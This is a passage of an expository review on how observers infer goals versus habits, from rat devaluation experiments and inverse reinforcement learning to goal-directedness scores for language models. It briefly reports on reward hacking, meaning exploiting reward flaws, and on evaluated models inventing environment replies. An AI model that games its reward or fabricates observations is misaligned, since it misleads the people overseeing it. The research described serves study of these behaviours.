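A thirsty mouse in an unchanged labyrinth runs to the water by the same passages whether it plans or acts from habit, so more recordings of the same kind won't show which it is doing. Blocking a passage or spoiling the water might show this, because only a planning mouse would change its behaviour once it knew about the change.

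### A walk to the shop

Suppose a walker goes to the same shop every morning. Main Street takes four minutes and the path through the park takes six. Getting to the shop is worth 10 to the walker, minus 1 for each minute on foot, so the trip is worth 6 by Main Street and 4 by the park, while staying at home is worth 0. A soft planner with α = 1 takes Main Street on 88 per cent of mornings. An observer who counted the walker's choices over many mornings would arrive at the same percentages without knowing there was a shop.

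One morning the walker reads that roadworks have closed Main Street two minutes from home. Going to the barrier and back before taking the park adds four minutes, so setting out along Main Street is now worth 10 − 4 − 6 = 0. Alternatively, the walker hears that the shop has closed for good, in which case the two walks are worth −4 and −6. The models predict:

| Morning | Model | Main Street | Park | Home |
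|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Either | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Main Street blocked | Goal | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| Shop closed | Goal | 2% | 0.2% | 98% |
| Either change | Fixed policy | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |

On an ordinary morning, nothing the walker does can change the odds between the goal model and the fixed policy. One walk through the park after the roadworks notice multiplies the odds in favour of the goal model by 8, and a morning at home after the shop closes multiplies them by 450. If the walker sets off along Main Street despite knowing that the shop has closed, the odds shift by a factor of 49 towards the fixed policy.

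Suppose the shop that someone walks to each morning closes. Their behaviour helps show whether they are planning after they learn of the closure but before experiencing its consequences has changed their habit. A planner who doesn't know the shop has closed will still go there as usual. After a week of finding it shut, even a walker who never plans, but stops doing things that are no longer rewarded, will stay at home.

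The observer also has to guess what the walker wants. Someone who walks mainly for exercise would carry on after the shop closed, and the goal model would predict wrongly even though the walker plans. The fixed-policy model has no record of anyone standing at a barrier, so its prediction there depends on which recorded situation it treats as similar. If that is an ordinary morning at the same spot, it predicts that the walker will keep going.

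### Pressing a lever for unwanted food

Psychologists have long run a version of the closed-shop test on rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard procedure, *outcome devaluation*, which Adams and Dickinson developed. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets less attractive by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the pellets with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, the rats return to the lever, but it no longer delivers pellets, so they can't learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant.

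Moderately trained rats press a lever less for a devalued pellet than for one they still want, while extensively trained rats keep pressing for the devalued one. Psychologists call the first behaviour goal-directed and the second a habit. Although both groups press readily during training, the goal model predicts how the moderately trained rats respond to devaluation, and the fixed policy predicts how the extensively trained rats respond.

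Later experiments make it harder to infer a habit from the amount of practice. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained three groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days. Before a three-minute test, each rat had an hour to eat either the food it had been earning, which devalued that food, or ordinary lab chow. Devaluation reduced lever pressing in the group trained for 8 days, but not in the groups trained for 2 or 16. Two days was hardly enough time to form a habit through repetition, so insensitivity to devaluation must have more than one cause. For example, a rat that doesn't yet know what the lever produces has no reason to stop pressing when it no longer wants the pellets.

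The way the task presents the lever also affects sensitivity to devaluation. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), each trial began when the lever slid into the chamber. The 13 rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but then quickly became insensitive. The lever's arrival seems to have become a cue that triggered pressing.

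A single animal can also behave in both ways at once. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021) reports that, after long training, mice kept pressing a lever for a devalued reward but licked less and checked the place where the reward arrived less often. The difference persisted days later. An observer who used only one model for the mouse would mispredict some of its actions.

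### Five attempts to give people habits

Only one experiment had shown the effect of long training in people when de Wit and colleagues began theirs. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people, in a brain scanner, to press keys for two snacks. They then let each person eat one of the snacks until they wanted no more. People with three days of training went on pressing for the unwanted snack more than people with one day. De Wit and colleagues tried to produce habits in five experiments, the last two of which were direct replications:

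| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 |
| Pressing a pedal to avoid a noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 |
| Pressing a key for coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 |
| Pressing a key for snacks, New York | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 |
| Pressing a key for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 |

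In the shock experiment, the researchers devalued one outcome by disconnecting the electrodes on one wrist. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the wrist still at risk. In the coin experiment, they announced a stock-market crash that made some coins worthless. People responded less for devalued outcomes in all five experiments, but longer training never reliably weakened this effect. The noise experiment came closest to showing such a weakening (p = 0.062), though the people with the most training were, if anything, more flexible than those with a medium amount. In each of the last three experiments, the data were roughly four times as probable if longer training made no difference to the effect of devaluation than if it did.

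This doesn't show that people have no habits. Participants sometimes responded for outcomes they no longer wanted, especially in the snack experiments. Three days may be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average, with a range of 18 to 254. Or people may form a habit in three days but easily override it in a quiet laboratory. Tricomi's participants were in a noisy and probably stressful scanner, which could have made overriding it harder. The instructions also differed. De Wit and colleagues told people at the start of every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more snacks, while Tricomi and colleagues gave instructions only on the first day.

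A devaluation test measures the balance between habit and goal-directed control, so someone who keeps responding for a worthless outcome may have a strong habit or a weak grasp of what the response leads to. De Wit and colleagues favour the second explanation for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who do badly on such tests. In an earlier study, these patients' failures were related to how well they knew which response produced which outcome, but not to how well they knew which response went with which signal. Someone who fails a devaluation test may therefore still be planning, but with an incomplete model of the environment.

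Later attempts to demonstrate habits in people have had mixed results. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* moved the task from the laboratory to a phone game, where longer training did make people less sensitive to devaluation. However, the most engaged players, who got more training and more rewards than the others, were also more likely to stay goal-directed, so repetition alone can't explain when habits form. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) examined the other standard test, which leaves the reward as attractive as before but reverses the rule, so that responding prevents the reward. This test didn't reveal habits.

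### Does a learned reward transfer better than a learned policy?

The usual argument for IRL is that a reward still applies after the environment changes, whereas a policy may not. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, asked whether estimating a reward is worth the trouble. They began with theory, in an environment that doesn't change. If a clone picks a different action from the demonstrator a fraction ε of the time, its average loss of value is at most

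2CRε / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest reward in absolute value. C equals 1 if the clone learned from the states the demonstrator typically visits. The matching bound for an IRL method called SCIRL has an additional error term, and its counterpart to C may be much larger than 1. Piot and colleagues conclude that, on this analysis, estimating a reward only adds errors.

This is weak evidence against IRL. With γ = 0.99, a clone that errs 1 per cent of the time has a loss bound of 200R, which is also the largest loss any policy could suffer. The two bounds also measure different things, because SCIRL's concerns the reward it learned and the clone's concerns the true reward.

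Piot and colleagues' experiments were more favourable to IRL. They generated random problems with 50 to 100 states and compared a clone with two IRL methods. The clone did quite well when every state-action pair had its own random reward, but badly when rewards were sparse or depended only on the state. They explain that looking far ahead matters less when rewards are everywhere, so copying individual actions works well enough. IRL's advantage was clearer still when they perturbed the transition probabilities. However, the IRL methods computed their policies using the full transition probabilities, which the clone never used. The goal model of the walker has a similar advantage, since the observer must add the closure of Main Street to it.

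Whether a reward can still be used to predict behaviour after the environment changes depends on its form. An action's *advantage* is its action value minus the value of the position, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for worse ones. In the four-position ring with a reward of 1 on North and γ = 0.9, the advantages at East are 0 for anticlockwise, −0.9 for staying and −1.71 for clockwise. If we use the advantages as a state-action reward, the best actions stay the same.

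Suppose someone swaps the controls, so that the clockwise command moves the agent anticlockwise and vice versa. At East, the anticlockwise command still carries no penalty, but it now takes the agent to South. At South, neither command carries a penalty, and they lead to East and West. At West, the command without a penalty leads back to South. No plan can earn more than 0, so an agent that starts anywhere but North will wander among the other three positions forever. A planner with the original reward on North would go straight there once it knew about the swap.

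Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the simplest version of their method learns exactly such advantages, adapted to a soft planner. The method trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's steps from a learner's, while the learner adjusts its policy to make them harder to tell apart. To get a reward that transfers, they split the classifier's score into a reward that depends only on the state and a second term, γh(s′) − h(s), that accounts for the rest. Adding the second term to the reward changes the reward for individual steps but not which policy is best.

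They also give two theorems for the case where the demonstrator's true reward depends only on the state. In the first, a learned reward that depends only on the state and reproduces the demonstrator's policy equals the true reward plus a constant, provided a chain of links connects all the states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some third state. In the second, a learned reward that gives the right policy under every possible transition model must depend only on the state.

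The first theorem holds when actions have deterministic outcomes, but its proof fails when outcomes are random. For example, an environment may have two states and two actions, with both actions leading from either state to the first state 75 per cent of the time and to the second otherwise. The states are linked, but the agent's choices have no effect, so every reward that depends only on the state gives the same soft policy. A reward for being in the second state and a penalty for being there therefore fit the behaviour equally well, but they would predict very different behaviour in an environment where actions affect the state.

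Fu and colleagues tested their method in a maze where the demonstrator had to go round the left side of a wall. They then moved the wall so that only the right side was open. Only their method with a state-dependent reward reached the goal consistently, while a copied policy headed for the blocked route. They also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then disabled and shrank its front legs. With the state-dependent reward, the ant crawled on its hind legs and scored 130, compared with −59 for a policy copied from the healthy ant and 316 for optimising the true reward.

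The type of reward did not, by itself, determine how well a method performed after the change. An older IRL method scored −43 on the disabled ant with a state-dependent reward and −45 with a state-action reward. In the maze, it scored about −40 with either reward, while the copied policy scored −30, so a badly estimated reward can be less useful after a change than an outdated policy.

### Fit against transfer

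These results conflict for the circling agent. Explaining the circling requires a state-action reward, but when the reward can depend on the action, accurate prediction on the ring does not guarantee accurate prediction elsewhere.

The reward λ log π(a | s), which copies a soft policy, gives every state a value of 0 whatever the actions lead to, so the soft planner will choose actions with the same probabilities after any change to the transition model. This reward therefore predicts, as the fixed policy does, that the walker will take Main Street on 88 per cent of mornings when the street is blocked. On the ring, the advantages used as a reward fitted the record equally well but made the agent avoid its goal. With no restriction on the reward, the record is no better evidence for either of these rewards than for one that would transfer correctly.

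Restricting the reward to "1 for each clockwise step, everywhere" is better, but it could still mean a reward for giving the clockwise command or for moving clockwise. On the original ring these always coincide. If someone swaps the controls, an agent that values the command will circle anticlockwise, while an agent that values the movement and knows about the swap will change commands and keep circling clockwise. A reward for circling can therefore transfer, but the observer needs a reason from outside the recorded behaviour to choose between the two interpretations.

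Restricting the reward to depend only on the state helped with the disabled ant, but it can also lower performance. On a standard running task called Half-Cheetah, with no change between training and testing, Fu and colleagues' method scored 1,840 with an unrestricted state-action reward and 892 with a state-only reward.

Skalse and Abate prove that when rewards may depend on the next state, behaviour under one transition model cannot guarantee that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies under any other. This holds for a wide class of planners.

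Observing the demonstrator in more environments can help when a restriction on the reward would be arbitrary. If the demonstrator has the same reward in two environments, the observer can discard every reward that fits only one of them. Earlier work gave the exact condition under which two environments determine a state-action reward up to a constant, assuming the observer knows the demonstrator's policy perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this condition is not enough with finite data. In their example, actions have no effect in one environment and almost none in the other. The opposite of the true reward fits the demonstrations in both almost perfectly, but does badly in a third environment where actions matter. They prove that a recovered reward transfers to any environment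 if the two original environments differ enough, by a measure they define, and the reward fits the demonstrations closely enough. A reward recovered from a single environment transfers reliably only when the environment changes slightly.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests these ideas in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The simulated demonstrators were soft planners, and each method received 100 of their trajectories. The table gives each method's worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly varied" column, the ten training environments differed from one another about equally. In the other column, some were much more alike than others.

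| What the method learned | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, from one environment (cloning) | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Reward, from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| One robust policy, from several | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Reward, from all ten in rotation | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward, from environments chosen for their information | 2.9 | 12.6 |

A reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a cloned policy in both columns, which contradicts the simplest form of the common claim that rewards transfer better than policies. In the evenly varied set, a single policy learned from several environments did far better than a reward learned from one, so most of the improvement came from the variety of the data. In the unevenly varied set, a reward learned from all ten environments barely beat a policy cloned from one. The clear gain in that set came from choosing environments that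 revealed something new about the reward.

In a maze version of the task, the most informative mazes were often unsolvable. When walls cut off every goal, the demonstrator moved at random, which showed that it had no preference among the places it could still reach. The closed shop is informative for much the same reason.

Even a small error in the estimated reward can cause problems in the new environment, because planning there compounds it. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose solving the equations for the old and new environments together instead of estimating the reward first and then planning with it. They prove that this removes the main effect of errors made in the old environment, and a test on a sepsis treatment simulator supported the theory. The method doesn't compensate for a demonstrator whose behaviour reveals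 too little about the reward.

### When a policy is enough

Many observers only want to predict what the demonstrator will do later in the same environment, and the transfer argument gives them no reason to infer a reward. In Fu and colleagues' tests without a change, a method that copied the policy scored 1,359 on the healthy ant and their IRL method scored 1,239. On Half-Cheetah, the copying method scored 1,643 and the IRL method 1,840. They call the overall difference negligible. Imitation remained competitive in the 2026 experiments when all the training environments revealed the same information about the reward. A policy can also suffer less from a poor model of where actions lead, as the perturbed-model test of policy recognition showed.

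After a change, a policy may predict behaviour better than an inferred reward if the demonstrator acts from habit. An observer who correctly inferred that a rat had learned to press a lever for pellets would predict that it stops when pellets make it ill. An overtrained rat keeps pressing, as a table of its past presses would predict. The transfer experiments above can't detect this failure because their demonstrators optimised a reward by design, and the researchers scored each method by how much of that reward it earned in the new environment. A test of prediction would put the same demonstrator in the new environment and compare its next actions with each model's predictions.

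What counts as a change also depends on the observer's record. If Main Street has closed several times before and the observer noted each closure, the observer can add "street open or closed" as a column in the table of counts. The fixed policy will then predict the detour through the park without representing the shop. It will fail when something happens that the record doesn't cover, such as the shop closing for the first time.

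## Deciding whether the demonstrator is better described as having goals

The walker example compared one goal with one fixed policy. An observer usually has many candidate goals and many candidate rules, and wants to know whether the goals as a group explain the behaviour better than the rules do. The observer can answer this with Bayes' theorem, but must first specify which goals and rules to consider.

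### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, call a system an *agent* when they describe it by a goal it pursues (an intentional model) and a *device* when they describe it by a rule that turns inputs into actions (a subintentional model). Anyone can describe any system either way, so Orseau and colleagues follow Dennett and ask only which description works better for a particular observer.

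A falling stone is poorly described as an agent, because a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it's too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. An agent in this sense doesn't have to plan. The network that proposed moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, could play well without looking ahead, yet the goal of winning takes only a few words to state, while the rule the network follows is an enormous list of numbers.

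To compare the two classes, the observer gives each goal g a prior weight w(g) and averages over the goals:

P(record | agent) = Σ w(g) P(record | g)

The likelihood for devices is the same kind of average over rules. Orseau and colleagues start with even odds between the classes, so the probability that the system is an agent is

P(agent | record) = P(record | agent) / [P(record | agent) + P(record | device)]

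They tried this on a triangle that moves around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. The agent class has four goals, one for each balloon. An agent picks a best action with probability 1 − ε and, when there is only one best action, each of the three others with probability ε/3. The observer averages the probability of the triangle's actions over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If every step has one best action and the triangle takes it in all 20 steps, the average is 1/21. If it makes one mistake at a particular step, the average is 1/1,260.

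A device's action depends only on what kind of cell is in front of it and which way it last moved. There are 24 such situations, so there are about 280 trillion deterministic rules for choosing an action in each. Orseau and colleagues estimate the action probabilities in each situation by starting every action with an imaginary count of 1, as in policy recognition.

The experimenters steered the triangle themselves. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of each whole path, so lower is better:

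| Path | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path to the balloon favours the agent class by about 940 to 1. The slow path also favours it, because the balloon is hard to reach and a rule about nearby walls does not easily explain how the triangle got there.

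The random path comes out as 92 per cent likely to be a device, but a uniform guess among the four actions would score 138.6, which is better than either class. The 92 per cent therefore shows only that the device class explained the path slightly less badly than the other class did, not that the triangle was following a rule.

The result for circling also depends on the observer not having considered staying on the circle as a possible goal. Every goal in the agent class is a single place to reach, and a single target can't explain circling here, just as it couldn't on the ring.

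Orseau and colleagues show how much it can matter whether the model lets agents change goals. In their example, a triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. With one fixed goal per agent, the agents score 92.1 and the devices 64.5, where lower is better, so the triangle looks like a device. They then let an agent keep its goal at step t with probability t/(t + 1) and otherwise draw a new one from the four possible goals. The agents' score improves to 30.3, and the odds are now roughly 700 trillion to 1 that the triangle is an agent.

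A change to a particular goal at step 20 has a prior probability of 1/84. That penalty is small relative to how much better the change explains the rest of the path, but for an agent that changed its goal at every turn, the penalty would apply each time. On the other paths, allowing goal changes made little difference.

### A robot and a lamp

The reason for the verdict is easier to see in a smaller example. Before each trial, an experimenter puts a robot in the middle of a track and a lamp at a randomly chosen end. The robot goes to the lamp in nine out of ten trials.

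Suppose the agent class contains two equally likely goals, reaching the lamp and reaching the dark end, and an agent acts on its goal 90 per cent of the time. The probability of the record is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or 0.0387, under the lamp goal and almost zero under the dark goal, so the average for the agent class is 0.0194. If the device class contains only a device that flips a coin, the probability of the record under that class is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.00098. The ratio of the two class probabilities, called the *Bayes factor*, is 20 in favour of the agent class.

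A second device, a reflex that turns the robot towards the brighter side 90 per cent of the time, makes exactly the same predictions as the lamp goal.

| Devices admitted | Bayes factor for "agent" | Probability of "agent", prior 50% | Probability of "agent", prior 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin only | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| Coin 90%, reflex 10% | 4.1 | 80% | 4% |
| Coin 50%, reflex 50% | 0.98 | 49% | 1% |

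More trials of the same kind can rule out the coin but can't distinguish the goal from the reflex. If the observer starts from even odds, the probability of "agent" therefore levels off at 83 per cent in the second row and 50 per cent in the third. The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. If the prior had been spread over 100 goals, 99 of which fitted the behaviour as poorly as the dark end, the Bayes factor against the coin would have been 0.4 instead of 20.

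Blocking the direct route with a screen, but leaving a way round, would show whether the robot has a goal or only a reflex, as the roadworks did for the walker. A robot that plans would take the detour, while one with only the reflex would push against the screen.

Orseau and colleagues consider a prior over every computable device, which avoids having to choose which devices to include. The prior halves a device's weight for each extra bit in its program. Some of these programs contain a planner and a goal. Such a program is longer than the goal alone only by the length of the planner, so no record, however long, can favour the agent class over the device class by more than a fixed factor.

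They also consider a prior that penalises running time. This would penalise planning in devices but not in agents, so everything might look like an agent. To correct for this, they suggest counting the length of the goal twice. That may restore the balance, but it gives the observer another setting to choose.

### Scoring goal-directedness

Some researchers want a score instead of a verdict. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, as the amount by which the best soft planner for some utility function predicts the behaviour better than a uniform guess. (A utility function plays the role of a reward here.) With k actions available at each decision,

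MEG = max over β of E[ Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k)) ]

where π_β is the soft planner's policy, β sets how reliably it chooses well, and the sum runs over decisions. For a single decision, MEG is ln k minus the lowest log loss that any β achieves.

In the paper's example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting β is ln 2, which gives a log loss of 0.50. A uniform guess gives 0.69, so MEG, the difference between them, is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

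Doubling the utilities or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score, and no system can be goal-directed towards something it can't affect. Because β can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could give such a mouse a negative score. Without that change, MEG can show that the cheese affects the mouse's behaviour, but not whether the mouse wants it.

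The robot that goes to the lamp nine times out of ten has a MEG score of 0.37 per trial. Over ten trials this adds up to about 3.7, the natural logarithm of 40, so the record is about 40 times more probable under the lamp goal than under a coin flip. The robot gets the same score if it has only the reflex, because MEG compares the goal with pure chance and not with a rule that predicts the behaviour well without a goal.

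When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score across a class of candidate functions, so the result depends largely on the class chosen. An agent that starts at a random position on the four-position ring and always steps clockwise has a MEG of zero if utilities are defined over positions, but ln 3 per step, the maximum, if they are defined over actions. MacDermott and colleagues say that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, and that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would be uninformative.

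One test of MEG used a four-by-ten grid with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. An optimal policy for reaching a single goal square scored 37.8 with the true reward. A policy that acted at random 10 per cent of the time scored 2.4 with the true reward, but 26.1 when the algorithm could search for a utility function. The drop probably occurs because the assumed soft planner rarely makes costly mistakes, while a random slip is as likely beside the cliff as anywhere else. A low score with a particular reward can therefore mean that the demonstrator's mistakes differ from those the assumed planner would make.

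MacDermott and colleagues also enlarged the goal. With three goal squares instead of one, the score with the true reward fell to 16.8, because more policies reach a large goal by accident. The score with an unknown utility stayed between 32 and 36 throughout. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted the policy better than the true reward did. The goal with the highest score therefore needn't be the demonstrator's goal.

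MEG also has practical limits. The observer must be able to run other policies in the environment, so a record of the demonstrator's behaviour isn't enough. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if one early action takes them to different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing behaviour under interventions might distinguish true goals from ones that happen to fit the observed behaviour, but they leave this to later work.

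Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways a policy could have arisen. The first is to draw a policy at random, and the second is to draw a reward function at random and solve for a nearly optimal policy. Their goal-directedness score is the probability of getting the policy the second way divided by the probability of getting it the first way. A stricter version draws only sparse reward functions, which are near zero almost everywhere, because an agent has to look further ahead to collect the rewards.

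The probability that a policy came from a reward is hard to calculate directly, so one method is to train a classifier to distinguish policies that came from a reward from random ones. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward, the policy's score is p/(1 − p). The test used 10,000 small environments, each with ten states and four actions. Half were solved, and the rest were given random policies. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state, which policies rated as goal-directed did less often. Those policies also reached states with more ways out.

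This clue could mislead an observer of the ring. The circling agent never stays put, so a classifier that relied on the clue would probably rate it as more goal-directed than an agent that went to its favourite position and stopped there.

### Language models

Xu and Rivera also tried a version of their classifier on LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model. They fine-tuned copies of it on mathematics problems, counting errors on every token (roughly, every word) in some copies and on only one or ten tokens per answer in others. A classifier that used the copies' internal activations could rank them correctly by how sparse this training signal was, even on a second set of problems, and its accuracy on the copies trained on every token exceeded 70 per cent. But the classifier learned to predict the sparsity of the training signal, which Xu and Rivera offer as an analogy to sparse rewards. That is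 only distantly related to whether a model pursues goals.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that scores such as MEG mix up goals with ability. A clumsy agent may be trying as hard as it can. They give the model a goal and measure how fully it uses its abilities to reach it:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

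In one task, the model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks out of three, four or five. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has an error of about 10 per cent. To find out what the model is capable of, its errors are first recorded on a task where it only estimates a block's height. A simulated builder then makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder's 17 cm and the model's 16 cm, the model scores 0.5, because its gain over random is half the simulated builder's.

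They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, and most scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Models that scored below 1 often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task, and encouraging them in the prompt helped only a little. They left out reasoning models, which tended to invent the environment's replies.

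This method tests commitment to a goal that the researchers chose. A model that stops measuring early may be only weakly committed to the tower, or it may be strongly committed to another goal, such as finishing quickly. Both cases produce the same score, and distinguishing them would require something like IRL.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes to a goal square. Its moves became less accurate as the mazes grew larger and more cluttered. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, as one would expect of a system pursuing the goal.

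When a locked door blocked the way through a maze, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door and the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a maze with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67 per cent of the time. These moves are consistent with either a weak desire for keys or a rule of thumb from the many texts and games in which keys matter.

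Arghal and colleagues think behaviour alone can't settle such questions. A system may fail because it lacks ability, and one with the wrong goal may behave well when that serves its purposes. They therefore trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several steps long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Such evidence could help distinguish a system that plans from one that only reacts. However, a successful probe shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it to choose its moves.

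Other researchers apply IRL to language models. Many of these models are trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback to produce answers that score well on a reward learned from people's preferences. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) treats such a model's answers as expert demonstrations and uses maximum-margin IRL to recover the reward. *IR³* (2026) also reconstructs a reward from the trained model. It then searches the reward for features linked to reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing what people wanted.

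*IR³* contrasts its method with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferences and ties the implicit reward to the model's own log-probabilities. That reward is close to λ log π(a | s), which only copies a policy. *IR³* instead learns a separate reward network that people can take apart and inspect, but unless something restricts the network, it could also just copy the policy.

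Language models have one advantage over mice, which is that their developers know the reward used in training and can compare the recovered reward with it. But a model may not have learned to pursue the reward it was trained on. Arghal and colleagues argue that behavioural experiments can in principle identify a goal, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent maximises utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments. They doubt that agents built on language models satisfy these assumptions.

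### A goal for every system

All these methods assume that having goals makes some detectable difference to behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They imagine a theorist who knows a system's complete policy, including how it would respond to any sequence of inputs, and asks which combinations of goal and belief would make that policy optimal.

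They represent each combination by an imaginary environment, which they call a *teleo-environment*, that responds to the system's actions with inputs. At any step it may also register a success that the system can't see, and the goal is to make this happen at least once. The imaginary environment stands for what the system believes, so it needn't resemble the real one. This gives the theorist more freedom than ordinary IRL, which usually takes the environment as known.

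McGregor and colleagues prove that every policy is optimal for some teleo-environment. This result alone could be trivial, because all policies are equally good if success is impossible. They also prove that every deterministic policy is the *only* optimal one for some teleo-environment. In their construction, the system believes that any deviation from the policy would make success impossible. The circling agent, for instance, believes that it could not succeed after a single anticlockwise step. Copying a policy into the beliefs therefore works just as well as copying it into the reward.

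Further experiments don't help decide whether the demonstrator is better described as having goals, because the theorist already knows what it would do if the shop closed or the food made it ill. Even when a rat keeps pressing the lever for pellets it no longer wants, its behaviour is optimal for some combination of goal and belief.

Random behaviour isn't reliable evidence that something is not an agent, either. With unlimited memory, a random policy can't be the only optimal one, since at least one of the deterministic policies it mixes does as well. But it can be if memory is limited, as McGregor and colleagues illustrate with a version of the *absent-minded driver*, a puzzle from decision theory. A driver has to pass one junction and turn off at the next, but can't tell the junctions apart or remember having passed one. Always turning and never turning both fail. Flipping a coin at each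 junction succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best the driver can do. Ben's coin-flipping on the ring might be the best policy for someone with a similar problem.

The beliefs that fit a policy can also be strange. Imagine an agent that needs only one success. Its first step succeeds 90 per cent of the time and takes it to room X. Otherwise the step fails and takes it to room Y, which looks the same. Only action A brings another success in X, and only action B brings success in Y. The agent should choose B, because its choice matters only if it is in Y. It then appears to an observer to be sure that it is in Y, although it is probably in X. McGregor and colleagues show that an observer can always update the attributed beliefs by Bayes' rule, provided the observer also assumes at each step that the agent hasn't succeeded yet.

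A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), questions the approach of *Agents and Devices*, in which Orseau and colleagues started with well-defined classes of agents and devices. It argues that if every system has goals that fit it, it is doubtful whether this approach can tell agents from non-agents even in principle. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It finds conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition, and argues that looking for goals inside a model has problems of its own.

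### What a relative verdict can do

The theorem shows that being optimal for some goal does not set agents apart. It is a weaker objection to Orseau and colleagues, who say from the start that their probability is relative to an observer. They test whether a short list of goals predicts behaviour better than a short list of rules. Beliefs that copy a policy are at least as complicated as the policy, so "it believes that any other step would be fatal" has no advantage over "it steps clockwise". The goal of reaching the cheese does have an advantage, because it can predict a mouse's route through thousands of mazes, each of which would otherwise need its own table of moves.

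McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework can't yet rank attributions, although Dennett thought the intentional stance far more productive for some systems than for others. They also doubt that the copied kind of attribution will often be useful. They suspect that the answer lies in the limits on what real agents can compute.

An observer who wants only a forecast can also keep both classes and average their predictions, weighted by the probability of each class. After ten trials with the robot, the chance that it goes to the lamp next time is about 89 per cent if the reflex started with a tenth of the weight among devices, and about 90 per cent if it started with half. The probability that the robot is an agent differs far more, at 80 per cent in the first case and 49 per cent in the second. This disagreement about goals makes no practical difference until someone puts up a screen,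 and an observer who has written down both classes can work out beforehand that putting one up is the experiment to run.

Fixing the classes also makes comparisons possible. If an observer uses the same goals and rules for rats with a little training and rats with a lot, any change in the verdict must come from a difference between the rats. An observer can also repeat the calculation with other plausible classes. If the triangle on its way to a second balloon had been classified as an agent both with and without switching, we could trust the result more.

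Comparing models shows only which of them best predicts the demonstrator's behaviour, so an observer who wants to help the demonstrator can't learn from the comparison whether it would mind being stopped. "Agent" here means that a model with goals predicts the behaviour well, and a demonstrator acting on reflex can be labelled an agent if the observer never considered a reflex as an explanation.

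### How people decide

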